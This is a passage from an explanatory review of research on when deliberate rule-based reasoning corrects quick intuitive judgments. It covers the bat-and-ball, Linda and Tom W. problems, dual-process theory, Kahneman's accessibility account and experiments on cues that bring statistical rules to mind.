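# When deliberate rule-based reasoning corrects intuitive judgments: how rules come to mind and what self-correction requires

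## Intuitive answers, learned rules and the problems used to study them

People often give a quick wrong answer to a problem even though they know a rule that would have given the right one. Psychologists call an answer intuitive if it comes to mind quickly and with little effort. They contrast this with deliberation, which is slow, effortful thinking that uses working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine information. In this field, a rule is a general principle of logic, probability or arithmetic that applies to problems with many different contents. Since about 1970, psychologists have studied when people use a rule to override an intuitive answer, which means rejecting that answer and giving the rule's answer instead, and why they so often fail to do so.

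The best-known example is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The task is to work out the price of the ball. Nearly all people think first of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10. If x is the price of the ball in dollars, the equation is x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so x = 0.05. Someone who answers 10 cents has in effect solved x + 1.00 = 1.10, as if the bat cost $1 rather than $1 more than the ball.

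The arithmetic in the bat-and-ball problem is well within a university student's reach, yet 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got the problem wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports these figures in *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2012), the text of his Nobel lecture. They come from Shane Frederick, a decision researcher who used such puzzles to study how people check their own thinking. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the three-item Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem and is used in many later studies.

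Experts make such mistakes in their own subject. Kahneman and Frederick (2012), in *Representativeness Revisited*, recall a 1969 survey that asked 84 people at two psychology meetings, some of whom had written statistics textbooks, how far a researcher can trust a study's results. Respondents put too much confidence in small samples, contrary to the law of large numbers, the principle that larger random samples tend to resemble their population more closely. Most knew enough to work out the right answers with a few lines of arithmetic, so ignorance of the rule cannot explain all such errors.

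### Linda, the survey and Tom W.

Three other problems that recur throughout the research test rules of probability. Like the bat-and-ball problem, they are conflict problems, designed so that the tempting answer differs from the answer the rule gives.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave people a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then ranked eight statements about Linda's present life by probability. Among 88 students with no background in statistics, 89% ranked the statement that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement above the statement that she is a bank teller.

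That ranking cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 20 of 1,000 women who fit the description are bank tellers, at most 20 can be feminist bank tellers. In general, a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, so P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Applying this rule doesn't require estimating any probabilities or using the description of Linda.

Statistics courses made little difference to the ranking. Among 53 graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course, 90% ranked the conjunction higher. Among 32 doctoral students in decision science at Stanford, who had taken several advanced courses, 85% did.

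Some of these people may have read the plain "bank teller", listed next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", as a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. On that reading, the popular ranking breaks no rule. Tversky and Kahneman tried to test this by having 119 other students rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives less reason for the narrow reading. The conjunction still got the higher rating from 82% of them, but students could have carried the narrow reading over to the scale. A medical version of the problem gives better evidence because the researchers asked about the reading directly. Physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms, and on average 91% of them put a pair of symptoms above the less likely member of the pair. When asked afterwards, 60 of 62 physicians said they had taken each symptom as one among those the patient might have, not as the only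 one.

The survey problem involves base rates, or how common each category is before anything is known about the particular case. *Adieu Bias* (Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a version in which 1,000 people took part in a survey, 995 of them American and 5 French. One participant, picked at random, is fond of wine, often goes on strike and gets a whole month of paid holiday. Is this person American or French? The answer that comes to mind is "French".

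Bayes' rule gives the way to combine the two pieces of information. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The base rates give prior odds of 995 to 5, or 199 to 1, in favour of an American. The likelihood ratio compares how often the description fits members of each group. Suppose for illustration that it fits 40% of French people and 2% of Americans. It is then 20 times as common among the French, which cuts the odds for an American from 199 to 1 to about 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. Counting people gives the same result. The description fits about 20 of the 995 Americans and 2 of the 5 French people, so about 20 of the 22 people it fits are American.

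The answer "American" holds for any likelihood ratio below 199. That is a high threshold, but a rich enough description can exceed it. If each of the three traits were six times as common among the French, and the traits were independent within each nationality, the ratio would be 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 and "French" would be slightly the better answer. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, discuss this weakness of base-rate problems using a more extreme example. If the groups are men and women and the description is "pregnant", the base rates no longer matter. Their experiments, like those of Franiatte and colleagues, therefore describe the person with a single mild trait, such as "strong" or "funny", and keep the base rates at or near 995 to 5. Even a very rough use of Bayes' rule then favours the larger group, and researchers score the base-rate answer as correct in this sense.

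Tom W. is the oldest of the three. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, describe him as intelligent but not truly creative, fond of order, a dull and mechanical writer with occasional flashes of science fiction, and short of sympathy for other people. Tom W. is now a graduate student, and the problem is to say in which field. Three separate groups worked on nine fields of study:

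- 69 people never saw the description and estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States were in each field.
- 65 people ranked the fields by how similar Tom W. was to the typical student in each.
- 114 graduate students of psychology ranked the fields by how likely Tom W. was to be studying in each.

The psychology students also learned that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was in high school, using projective tests, in which a person interprets ambiguous material such as inkblots. The students had little confidence in such tests. Their median estimate was that predictions of a student's field based on these tests would be correct 23% of the time, compared with 53% for predictions based on what high school students say about their own interests and plans.

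The first group estimated that 7% of graduate students were in computer science and 20% in the humanities and education, so the prior odds were about 3 to 1 against computer science. An accurate sketch would have to fit computer science students three times as often as humanities and education students to make the two fields equally likely. Yet more than 95% of the psychology students ranked computer science as likelier. Across the nine fields, judged likelihood correlated .97 with judged resemblance, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It correlated −.65 with the estimated base rates, so people tended to rank smaller fields as likelier.

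Unlike Linda's two statements, the fields here have no single correct ranking. Bayes' rule requires the ranking to move towards the base rates, by an amount that depends on how reliable the sketch is. Kahneman and Tversky point out that people are justified in ignoring the base rate entirely only if they expect to be infallible. They also found that people can use base rates when they have no competing information. In a companion study, participants knew only that a student called Don was in his first year of graduate school. Their rankings for Don had a correlation of .74 with the estimated sizes of the fields.

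### Attribute substitution

Kahneman and Frederick explain the answers about Linda and Tom W. by attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier, related question in place of a hard one without noticing the switch. Kahneman calls the attribute to be judged, here probability, the *target attribute*, and the related one people use instead, here resemblance, the *heuristic attribute*. Resemblance comes to mind more readily, and people express their impression of it as if it were a judgment of probability. Tom W. resembles a computer science student, so people rank computer science near the top of the list.

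The ranking studies test this idea by putting the two questions to different people. If people judge probability by assessing resemblance, their rankings should match those of people asked about resemblance. The correlation between the two sets of rankings was .97 for Tom W. For Linda, it was .99 according to Kahneman and .98 according to the original paper. In the resemblance group, 85% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, close to the 89% in the probability group. That ranking is sensible as a judgment of resemblance, since Linda does sound more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but it is an error as a judgment of probability.

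Kahneman thinks it very unlikely that educated people have a concept of probability that coincides with similarity, so he doubts that the participants switched nothing and simply took "probable" to mean "similar". The rankings for Don support him, because people who had no description ranked the fields by size. The correlations are limited in another way, because they compare the average rankings of whole groups and cannot show the order of events in one person's head. A psychology student who briefly considered the base rates and then dropped them would have produced the same ranking as one who never thought of them.

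### System 1 and System 2

Much of the literature describes these events in terms of two systems. Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 2000, and Kahneman made them famous. System 1 refers to processes that are fast, automatic, effortless, associative and hard to control. System 2 refers to processes that are slower, effortful and deliberately controlled, proceed one step at a time, and can follow a rule. Many researchers write "Type 1" and "Type 2" for the same distinction. The labels refer to kinds of process, not to parts of the brain or agents inside a person, although Kahneman admits to using anthropomorphic terms and often writes as if System 2 were a rather lax supervisor.

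Speed and effort also come in degrees. Kahneman treats effort as a continuum and notes that skill makes mental operations less effortful. A chess master, for example, sees at a glance what a novice has to work out.

Bago and De Neys warn against assuming that System 1 produces the errors and System 2 the correct answers. A quick answer may be right, by luck or otherwise, and a person may deliberate at length and go wrong. The standard theory makes a narrower claim about conflict problems, that the typical reasoner first arrives at the tempting answer and reaches the correct one only if they then deliberate. Researchers call this the default-interventionist view. Kahneman adds that whether the correction happens depends largely on how easily the relevant rule comes to mind.

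Deliberation can do more than correct intuitive answers. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* lists four functions: controlling a response, generating one, justifying one, and regulation. Someone who thinks hard about the Linda problem may use all of that effort to find reasons for their first answer.

### The two-response procedure

The default-interventionist view makes a claim about the order of intuition and deliberation, which is difficult to observe. Correct answers to conflict problems tend to take longer than tempting ones, but as Bago and De Neys point out, this does not show that the people who answered correctly began with the wrong answer. They may have started to deliberate at once and never considered the wrong one. Frederick noted, based on what people said and scribbled in the margin, that those who solve the bat-and-ball problem often think of 10 cents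 first, but he gave no count.

Valerie Thompson and colleagues devised a more direct method, the two-response procedure, in which each person answers every problem twice. The early version simply instructed participants to give the first answer that came to mind. They then saw the problem again and took as long as they liked over a final answer. But nothing stopped them from deliberating before the first answer, and people may have little insight into which of their thoughts came first. Later versions therefore add a deadline and a memory task.

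Each trial in the experiment of Franiatte and colleagues begins with the first sentence of the problem, shown for two seconds. Then a grid of nine squares with four dots appears for another two seconds, and the participant must remember the pattern, which occupies working memory. The full problem follows, with a time limit of 3 seconds for base-rate problems like the survey, 5 seconds for conjunction problems like Linda, and 8 seconds for problems like the bat and ball. After answering, the participant rates their confidence from 0 to 100% and picks the dot pattern from four options. The same problem then returns with no time limit and nothing to remember, and the participant gives a final answer and a second confidence rating. The researchers discard trials on which the participant missed the deadline or chose the wrong pattern, because the constraints may not have worked.

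Most such experiments mix conflict problems with no-conflict versions, in which the tempting answer is also correct. Reversing the numbers in the survey to 995 French people and 5 Americans creates a no-conflict version. People who follow the tempting answer will do well on the no-conflict version and badly on the conflict version, whereas people who guess will do badly on both.

On each trial, a person's initial and final answers may both be wrong, both be right, change from wrong to right, or change from right to wrong. The default-interventionist view predicts that people who end up with the correct answer to a conflict problem started with a wrong one. Bago and De Neys used the procedure to measure how often correct final answers follow wrong initial ones.

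A change from wrong to right shows that the extra time, the freed memory or the second look at the problem made a difference, but not which of them did, or that the person applied the rule. On a problem with two options, someone who switches after a wrong first answer will be right even without applying the rule. In *Explaining Normative-Deliberative Gaps is Essential to Dual Process Theorizing*, Stupple and Ball warn more generally against inferring deliberation from people's answers, because an answer also depends on how the person understood the task and which strategy they prefer.

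Two identical answers are even harder to interpret. A person who is wrong both times may not have reconsidered, or may have thought for a minute and found a justification for the first answer. Some people may also repeat an answer to seem consistent. Two correct answers suggest that the person had nothing to correct, provided that the first came without deliberation, which no deadline can guarantee. The theory gives no cutoff in seconds between intuitive and deliberate processes, only the claim that intuitive ones are faster. Bago and De Neys chose a practical limit. They timed people who only read the problems and clicked on an answer at random, which took an average of 2.9 seconds for base-rate problems and 2.6 for syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion), and set the limit at 3 seconds. That leaves little time for reasoning, though fast readers will still have some.

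## Why knowing a rule is not enough: the accessibility account

The two-response procedure records whether people change a wrong first answer, but not why so many who know the relevant rule keep that answer. Kahneman and Frederick proposed the best-known explanation, which Kahneman developed in his Nobel lecture. They argue that knowing a rule is of little use unless it comes to mind while the person is still working on the problem.

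### Two failures behind each error

Kahneman holds that a wrong intuitive answer involves two failures. An intuitive process produces the answer, and the person then fails to notice and correct it. In his visual example, people use blur to judge distance because distant mountains look blurred, and on a hazy day they overestimate how far away the mountains are. The mountains *look* too far away because the visual system makes no allowance for haze. Observers know the day is hazy and could reduce their estimates, but most of the time they don't, so they also *judge* the mountains to be too far away.

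This claim is partly true by definition, since Kahneman assumes that System 2 endorses every judgment a person expresses, even if only passively. It is still useful because it raises the question of why psychology students who distrusted the sketch, and could have taken the sizes of the fields into account, let their ranking stand. Tom W.'s resemblance to a computer science student explains only where that ranking came from.

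Accessibility, or how easily a thought comes to mind at a given moment, may explain why people fail to use rules they know. In Kahneman's example, people see the height of a tower of blocks at once but have to work out how much area the blocks would cover if laid flat, and the reverse is true when the blocks are laid flat. Accessibility depends on what is in front of a person, what stands out, where they direct their attention, what they were just thinking about and what they have practised. The accessibility of rules varies in the same way, so a researcher may think of the law of large numbers when planning an experiment but forget it when judging a new colleague after one lunch.

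Kahneman then predicts that people will override an intuitive judgment that breaks a rule they accept, as long as the rule comes to mind early enough. He doesn't say how early, but presumably he means before the person settles on an answer.

### Adjusting an answer and replacing it

Kahneman imagines what people might have said to themselves if they had corrected their answers about Tom W. and Linda. They might have thought that Tom W. does look like a library science student, but that the humanities and social sciences have many more students, so they should adjust their ranking. They might also have thought that Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, so they must rank the two accordingly.

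In the Tom W. problem, a person adjusts their first impression when they notice something it left out, but their answer still starts from that impression. In the Linda problem, the conjunction rule overrides the impression because it settles how the two statements rank in probability, so Linda's resemblance to a feminist no longer matters.

An adjustment can go in the right direction and still be too small. Suppose Tom W.'s description fits four times as large a share of computer science students as of humanities and education students. Someone who relies on the description alone will think he is four times as likely to be in computer science. The estimated base rates, 7% for computer science and 20% for humanities and education, reduce the odds to 4 × 7/20, or 1.4 to 1. A person who remembers the base rates and lowers the odds to 3 to 1 has used the right principle, but the result is still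 more than twice the correct odds. Kahneman thinks adjustment is the more common form of correction, and that it usually falls short because people start from their first impression.

The difference also affects what an experiment can detect. A ranking of Linda's two statements either obeys the conjunction rule or breaks it, so scoring answers as right or wrong will reveal an override. The same scoring can miss an adjustment, because someone who lowers the odds favoring computer science from 4:1 to 3:1 still ranks it first.

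### Why people do not notice the substitution

The graduate students who took part were capable of either correction, but very few made one. Kahneman attributes this partly to attribute substitution happening without people noticing. Resemblance is relevant to the question and people feel confident in it, so they have little reason to doubt their answer, perhaps even less than in the bat-and-ball problem, where adding up the two prices shows that 10 cents is wrong. In the Linda problem, people have no such check unless they think of the conjunction rule.

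Kahneman describes doubt as the awareness that one can think incompatible thoughts about the same thing. He illustrates this with an ambiguous character that people read as a letter among letters and as a number among numbers. People who see only one version don't realize that another reading is possible. Similarly, someone who has only the answer suggested by resemblance in mind has no conflicting answer to make them doubt it.

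Kahneman suggests two remedies: making people more vigilant about their first answers, and giving them stronger cues to the relevant rule, such as wording that mentions random sampling. A vigilant person who rereads the description of Linda may find it as convincing as before, because checking an answer does not by itself bring the conjunction rule to mind. A cue can do so even for someone who had no doubts.

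On this view, people trained in statistics still think of the intuitive answer, but they also know a rule that can help them when something reminds them of it.

### Not understanding a rule and not applying it

All this assumes that people know the rule they fail to use, which researchers have to establish separately. Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *On the study of statistical intuitions*, distinguish an *error of comprehension*, in which a person does not recognise that the rule is valid, from an *error of application*, in which a person knows and accepts the rule but does not apply it. The clearest sign of an error of application is that people see the mistake with little or no prompting and wonder how they could have missed it.

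One of the two researchers asked many squash players whether a game to 9 points or a game to 15 gives the better player a better chance of winning. Most said that it made no difference. The researcher then pointed out that an unusual result is less likely in a large sample than in a small one, so the better player should prefer the longer game. Nearly all of them accepted this immediately and admitted that they had been wrong. They understood the effect of sample size but had not thought of a game as a sample. If the better player wins 55% of rallies and every rally scores a point, that player will win about 66% of games to 9 and about 71% of games to 15. The test was informal, though, and some players may have agreed out of politeness.

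Tversky and Kahneman's work on Linda provides firmer evidence. In a short version of the problem, participants judged which of two statements was more probable. Among undergraduates with no training in statistics, 86% chose the conjunction, compared with 50% of psychology graduate students. The difference between the groups disappeared when the two statements appeared in the full list of eight. Statistical training therefore helped only when the relation between the statements was easy to see.

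To find out who understood the conjunction rule, the researchers asked untrained students whether the probability of X is always greater than the probability of X and Y, and 81% said yes. (Some of the others may have objected to "always greater", since the two can be equal.) Students also read an argument for each answer to the Linda problem, one based on the conjunction rule and the other on resemblance, and marked those they considered correct. 83% of the psychology graduate students marked the argument from the rule as correct, but only 43% of the untrained undergraduates did.

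For most of the graduate students, then, the mistake in the longer list looks like an error of application. The undergraduates are harder to classify because most accepted the rule in the abstract, but fewer than half accepted an argument based on it when the description of Linda suggested the opposite answer. The number of people counted as knowing a rule therefore depends on how researchers ask.

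People who can apply a rule in one setting may fail to apply it in another. In the psychologist Peter Wason's four-card problem, the cards show A, T, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they should turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4. Wason and a colleague confronted people with the inconsistencies in their answers, but this did little to improve later attempts, which Kahneman and Tversky take as a sign of an error of comprehension. Yet people who failed the card problem easily used the same logic to check whether sealed letters carried a five-cent stamp.

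A test of understanding may also teach people the rule it is meant to measure. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate this with an imaginary conversation in which Socrates asks a student whether a large or a small hospital more often records days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys. A series of easy questions about samples leads the student towards the right answer, the small hospital. The student's agreement at the end would not show that they had known the answer all along. The psychologist Martin Braine proposed a stricter standard, under which a statement counts as intuitive only if people find it compelling immediately and can defend it in a single step. The squash argument nearly meets that standard, but the hospital conversation does not.

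### Knowledge, detection and override

In the chapter *Overcoming Miserly Processing* (2020; first published in English in 2016), Stanovich argues that the accessibility account leaves out a step. Kahneman and Frederick had suggested that people with greater cognitive ability do better because they are more likely to know the relevant rules and recognise when those rules apply. Stanovich points out that someone may do both and still give the tempting answer, because resolving the conflict takes further mental effort. He therefore lists three requirements: knowing the rule (part of what he calls "mindware"), detecting that it conflicts with the first answer, and overriding that answer.

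According to Thompson (2018), to override an intuitive answer a person must hold it back, represent the problem differently, carry out the necessary logical or numerical steps, and be willing to make the effort. In the bat-and-ball problem, this means setting aside the answer of 10 cents, reading $1 as the difference in price between the bat and the ball, and solving the equation.

The three requirements depend on one another. People who don't know the conjunction rule cannot notice that their answer breaks it, and people who notice nothing wrong have no reason to hold back. Stanovich therefore uses the term "override failure" only for cases where someone detects the conflict and deliberates but still gives the intuitive answer. His example of such a conflict comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who knew that the conjunction about Linda was less probable but still heard a voice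 in his head protesting that she couldn't be a bank teller. Stanovich thinks most people who get the problem wrong feel little or no such conflict.

In the same chapter and in a 2018 article, Stanovich places these outcomes on a scale that runs from not knowing a rule to using it automatically:

- The person does not know the rule, so no conflict can arise.
- The person has learned the rule but does not notice that the first answer conflicts with it.
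- The person notices the conflict but fails to override the first answer.
- The person knows the rule well enough to override the first answer.
- The rule has become automatic, so the correct answer comes first and there is nothing to override.

If this is right, people who have learned a rule better should detect conflicts more easily. Burič (2023), in *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility*, tested this prediction with 196 adults, using syllogisms and base-rate problems. Burič measured how automatic the rules had become by using the two-response procedure and counting correct first answers to neutral problems, which have no tempting wrong answer. Burič measured detection by comparing response times and confidence on conflict problems that participants got wrong with those on no-conflict problems that they got right.

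Participants with more automatic knowledge did somewhat better on the conflict problems, with correlations of .19 for syllogisms and .29 for base-rate problems. But that knowledge was related to only one of the detection measures, and it no longer predicted accuracy once the analysis included other variables. Burič concludes that the results give the model little support, but cautions that once a rule is fully automatic, the correct answer may come to mind so strongly that no conflict remains to detect. Detection could then rise along most of Stanovich's scale and fall at the end, a pattern a simple correlation could miss.

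### Following a rule or only agreeing with it

A person can give the answer that a rule requires without using the rule. In the survey problem, someone might choose "American" just because 995 is a strikingly large number. The results of *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* suggest that many people who seemed to use base rates properly may often have relied on statistically irrelevant information.

In *The case for rules in reasoning*, Smith, Langston and Nisbett (1992) proposed eight criteria for deciding whether people use abstract rules. Under these criteria, people who follow a rule should do about as well with unfamiliar or abstract material as with familiar, concrete material, and practice in one subject should help them in another. A problem should be easier just after another that uses the same rule, and harder if it requires more rules. People may also mention the rule when thinking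 aloud, or apply it too widely while still learning it, as children do when they say "goed" for "went".

None of these signs is decisive on its own. For example, people can use rules that they cannot put into words, so failing to state a rule is weak evidence that someone isn't using it. Smith and colleagues argue that people use several abstract rules, including modus ponens (if p then q; p; therefore q) and rules about contracts. This may help explain the four-card results. A sealed letter without a stamp breaks an obligation, so the letter version may bring to mind a rule about obligations that the version with vowels and even numbers does not.

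In 1996, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman suggested another kind of evidence. He distinguished rule-based thinking from associative thinking, which relies on similarity, and pointed to cases like Gould's, in which a person feels drawn to one answer while believing another. Such cases suggest that two processes have produced two answers, but the feeling of conflict does not show that either process used an abstract rule. Kahneman follows Sloman in assigning statistical rules to System 2, but *Do intuitive and deliberate judgments rely on two distinct neural systems?* notes that some psychologists think the same rules can underlie both intuitive and deliberate judgments. Following a rule also does not guarantee a correct answer, because the rules people apply when they deliberate are sometimes false.

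### The steps as a chain

A simple formula shows how the requirements combine:

final accuracy = c + (1 − c) × k × d × a × e

The proportion of people whose first answer is already right is c. Among the others, k is the proportion who know the rule. Of those who know it, d is the proportion who doubt their first answer. Of those who doubt it, a is the proportion who recall the rule in time, and of those who recall it, e is the proportion who carry it through correctly. The values below are invented for illustration. The starting values are c = .10, k = .90, d = .40, a = .50 and e = .70, and the table applies them to 1,000 people.

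| | Starting values | Doubt doubled | Only 20% know the rule | Only 20% know the rule, doubt doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First answer wrong | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Of these, know the rule | 810 | 810 | 180 | 180 |
| Of these, doubt the answer | 324 | 648 | 72 | 144 |
| Of these, recall the rule | 162 | 324 | 36 | 72 |
| Of these, carry it through | 113 | 227 | 25 | 50 |
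| Final answer right | 213 (21%) | 327 (33%) | 125 (12.5%) | 150 (15%) |

With the starting values, only 21% of people reach the right answer, even though 90% of those who began with a wrong one know the rule. Teaching the rule to the remaining 10% would raise accuracy only to about 23%, while doubling the rate of doubt would raise accuracy to 33%. In a group where only 20% know the rule, the same increase in doubt would raise accuracy from about 12.5% to 15%. A warning to be careful could therefore seem effective in one group and almost useless in another, even if it made both equally doubtful.

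Doubling the rate of recall instead of the rate of doubt would also give 33%, so researchers cannot tell from final accuracy alone which step a warning, a cue or a lesson has improved.

Real reasoning is less orderly than the formula. Someone working on the Linda problem may doubt their answer only because they thought of the conjunction rule, in which case a single cue could improve both steps. Stanovich suggests that detecting a conflict and having learned the rule well may be a single process. The formula also omits partial adjustments, lucky guesses and people who abandon a correct first answer.

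### Is the account circular?

Kahneman's prediction would be circular if the only evidence that a rule came to mind early enough were that the person corrected the answer. Any uncorrected error could then be explained by saying that the rule was not accessible enough, so no result could count against the theory.

Kahneman replies that psychologists know from other evidence what makes rules easier or harder to think of, and that much of this is common knowledge. Researchers can therefore predict in advance that a cue will reduce errors, and then test the prediction. Accessibility also has other measurable effects. Judgments of less accessible properties should take longer, and should suffer more when people are doing something else at the same time, such as remembering a string of digits.

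The accessibility account explains differences between conditions well, but it works less well for differences between people in the same conditions. Half of the psychology graduate students got the short Linda problem wrong. Saying the rule was less accessible to them adds nothing unless someone measures its accessibility separately. Kahneman concedes that there is no general theory of accessibility and no prospect of one soon, but he thinks this hardly reduces the concept's usefulness. In a thesis on what prompts people to think analytically, Pennycook notes a related criticism, that dual-process theories have been unclear about when people will think analytically and when they will rely on intuition.

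The phrase "early enough" could also protect the prediction from counterexamples. If a person thinks of a rule, accepts it and still gives the tempting answer, a defender of the theory could always say that the rule came too late. It is better to accept that recalling a rule is sometimes not enough, as Stanovich does by making override a separate requirement. This makes the prediction more modest but testable.

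### Do the illusions disappear?

Gigerenzer (1991) criticises the comparison between errors of judgment and visual illusions. Visual illusions persist when people know about them, whereas psychologists can design versions of the judgment problems in which the errors largely disappear. Critics have used such results to question whether the idea of heuristics and biases is useful. Kahneman thinks his account explains these results, because it implies that errors become less common when the problem or its setting brings the right rule to mind.

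Both sides can therefore accept the same experiments but disagree about why the new versions help. The new versions may remind people of a rule, change what people take the question to mean, or just draw attention to a number. Kahneman and Tversky describe research that supports the last possibility. People became sensitive to base rates when they saw a series of problems that differed only in their base rates. In another study, the same kind of series made people sensitive to base rates that were irrelevant to the answer. People seem to have responded to what the researchers varied, whether or not a rule required it.

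Kahneman recommends that researchers who study intuition give each version of a problem to different people, so that nobody can infer what matters by comparing the versions. Everyday problems contain hints to varying degrees, so the error rates from such experiments may not match those outside the laboratory.

Gigerenzer also disputes the standard psychologists use to call these answers errors. Some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, so for them the question of how probable it is that Linda is a bank teller has no correct answer. The accessibility account avoids part of this dispute because it concerns rules that people accept. A graduate student who endorses the conjunction rule and then ranks the conjunction higher has made a mistake by their own standard. Kahneman's prediction does not apply to the 57% of undergraduates who did not endorse the argument from the rule,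 unless they come to accept that argument.

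## Cues that bring a statistical or logical rule to mind

A cue is a feature of a problem or its setting that makes a rule easier to think of. If people often know a rule but fail to think of it, a small change that adds a cue should reduce their errors without teaching them anything. Researchers usually test a possible cue by giving one group a problem that contains it and another group the same problem without it. Both groups should know the rule equally well, so any difference in their answers must come from what they thought of or how they understood the question.

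### Three conditions for statistical thinking

People with no training in statistics often reason well about chance. *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) gives the example of a grandparent who says they can't understand why all nine of their grandchildren are boys. The remark sounds sensible, but it would sound odd from someone with only three grandchildren. If boys and girls are equally likely, three grandchildren will all be boys one time in 8, and nine only one time in 512. Few listeners calculate this, but they sense that luck explains three boys more easily than nine. A statistical heuristic is a rough everyday version of a statistical principle, such as trusting larger samples more.

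Most people ignore sample size in the hospital problem. Nisbett and colleagues propose three conditions that make people more likely to use the statistical heuristics they have.

People are more likely to think of a statistical rule when they can easily see what the possible outcomes are and how they are being sampled. A die has six faces and anyone can roll it again, so it is natural to think of a few rolls as a sample. It is much harder to list the ways someone might respond to a stranger in trouble, or to say whether repeating the event would mean putting the same person in a new situation or a new person in the same situation. People who don't see an event as one of many possible observations have no reason to think about sample size.

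People are also more likely to think of a statistical rule when chance plays a visible part. Footballs bounce unpredictably, and students know that a noisy evening before an exam can lower their mark. Chance is harder to see in a job interview. A candidate may seem dull only because they are trying unusually hard to appear dignified, and the interviewer rarely finds out how well the rejected candidates would have done. Kahneman suggested to Nisbett and colleagues that people expect a brief meeting to show the whole person in miniature, when it is only a sample of that person's behavior.

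The third condition is a culture that treats the events statistically, as modern societies do with sport, weather and accidents. The psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder found that many children between 7 and 10 understood that a spinner is more likely to reach every colour if it spins more often. Nisbett and colleagues doubt that a medieval child would have reasoned this way. None of their experiments varies culture separately, so this condition has less direct support than the other two.

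### When sample size seems to matter

Nisbett and colleagues tested whether people think about sample size only when they expect variation. They asked 46 students to imagine exploring a little-known island and finding a rare element called floridium that conducts electricity, a blue bird called a shreeble, and a tribesman who is brown-skinned and obese. The students estimated what percentage of all floridium, shreebles or tribesmen shared each property. Some read about one example of each kind, and others read about three or 20 examples that all had the same properties.

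The law of large numbers matters more for some of these properties than for others. Suppose a person starts out regarding every possible frequency of a property as equally likely. If all *n* members of a random sample have the property, the best estimate of its frequency is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 67% after one case, 80% after three and 95% after 20. But a person who is sure that all samples of an element behave alike can estimate 100% after testing one.

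The students distinguished between uniform and variable properties. Even after a single sample, their most common estimate was 100% for both floridium and the tribe's skin colour. They were more cautious about obesity after 20 obese tribesmen than about floridium after one piece. When asked for reasons, 31 of the 46 said that an element would be uniform in whether it conducts electricity, and 31 said that tribesmen would vary in weight. Larger samples clearly raised the estimates for obesity. The evidence that they also did so for the birds' colour was weaker, since chance alone would produce a trend that strong about one time in nine.

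Beliefs about variation are easy to influence. In another experiment, 115 students at the University of Michigan watched videos in which a student made a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music. They then estimated how 100 students at the same university had chosen. Half of them had first listed the university's most common majors, ethnic backgrounds and religions. These students generalised more from the one person they saw, probably because the lists drew their attention to what students have in common. A cue can therefore make people more or less cautious about a small sample.

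### Making chance visible

Nisbett and colleagues tested a cue that points to the role of chance, using a story about David L., a high school student choosing between a small liberal arts college and an Ivy League university. His friends at the college like it very much, while his friends at the university have many complaints. David then spends a day at each. At the college, people seem cold and a professor is abrupt with him, but he enjoys the university. Participants were asked which school he should choose.

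The friends have seen far more of the two places than David has. Yet 74% of the students who read this version recommended the university, in line with his one-day visits. Other students read that David had listed the classes and places he might visit at each campus, then chosen among them by dropping a pencil on the list without looking. Only 56% of this group recommended the university, and 56% gave a statistical reason, such as the small amount David had seen, compared with 35% of the first group. The 157 participants were introductory psychology students, and 87% had never taken a statistics course, so most already had the idea that the cue brought to mind.

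The pencil should have made David's visits more trustworthy, because a random selection is less likely to give a one-sided picture of a campus. But the students trusted the visits less, because the list and the pencil made it obvious how much David had not seen. The cue reminded them that small samples are unreliable, but many seem to have overlooked another statistical principle, that random samples are better than haphazard ones.

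Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, used a similar cue with people who had different amounts of training. Participants wrote down why they thought a businesswoman was usually disappointed when she returned to restaurants where her first meal had been excellent. A statistical answer is that even a mediocre restaurant sometimes serves an excellent meal, so one meal is a poor guide to its usual quality. Other answers give a specific cause, such as the chef leaving or the customer expecting too much. In the version with the cue, a businessman in Japan cannot read the menu and orders by dropping a pencil on it.

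Each version went to 21 students without statistical training. Only one (5%) gave a statistical answer to the first version, compared with about ten (50%) for the version with the pencil. Among technical staff at a research laboratory, nearly all of whom had doctorates and had taken many statistics courses, about 80% gave a statistical answer even without the cue.

The cue did not affect the quality of the statistical answers. Only 10% of the untrained students' statistical answers explained clearly that one meal is a small sample, compared with almost 80% of the scientists'. The pencil cue made the untrained students think of luck, but most could not explain why luck mattered.

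The comparison between the groups has two weaknesses. People with doctorates in technical subjects probably differ from undergraduates in mathematical ability as well as training, as Nisbett and colleagues acknowledge. The groups also answered in different settings, the undergraduates at a lecture on attitudes and the scientists at a colloquium on probabilistic reasoning, which could itself have been a cue. Neither weakness affects the comparison between 5% and 50%, because both figures come from students at the same lecture.

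### Experience and subject matter

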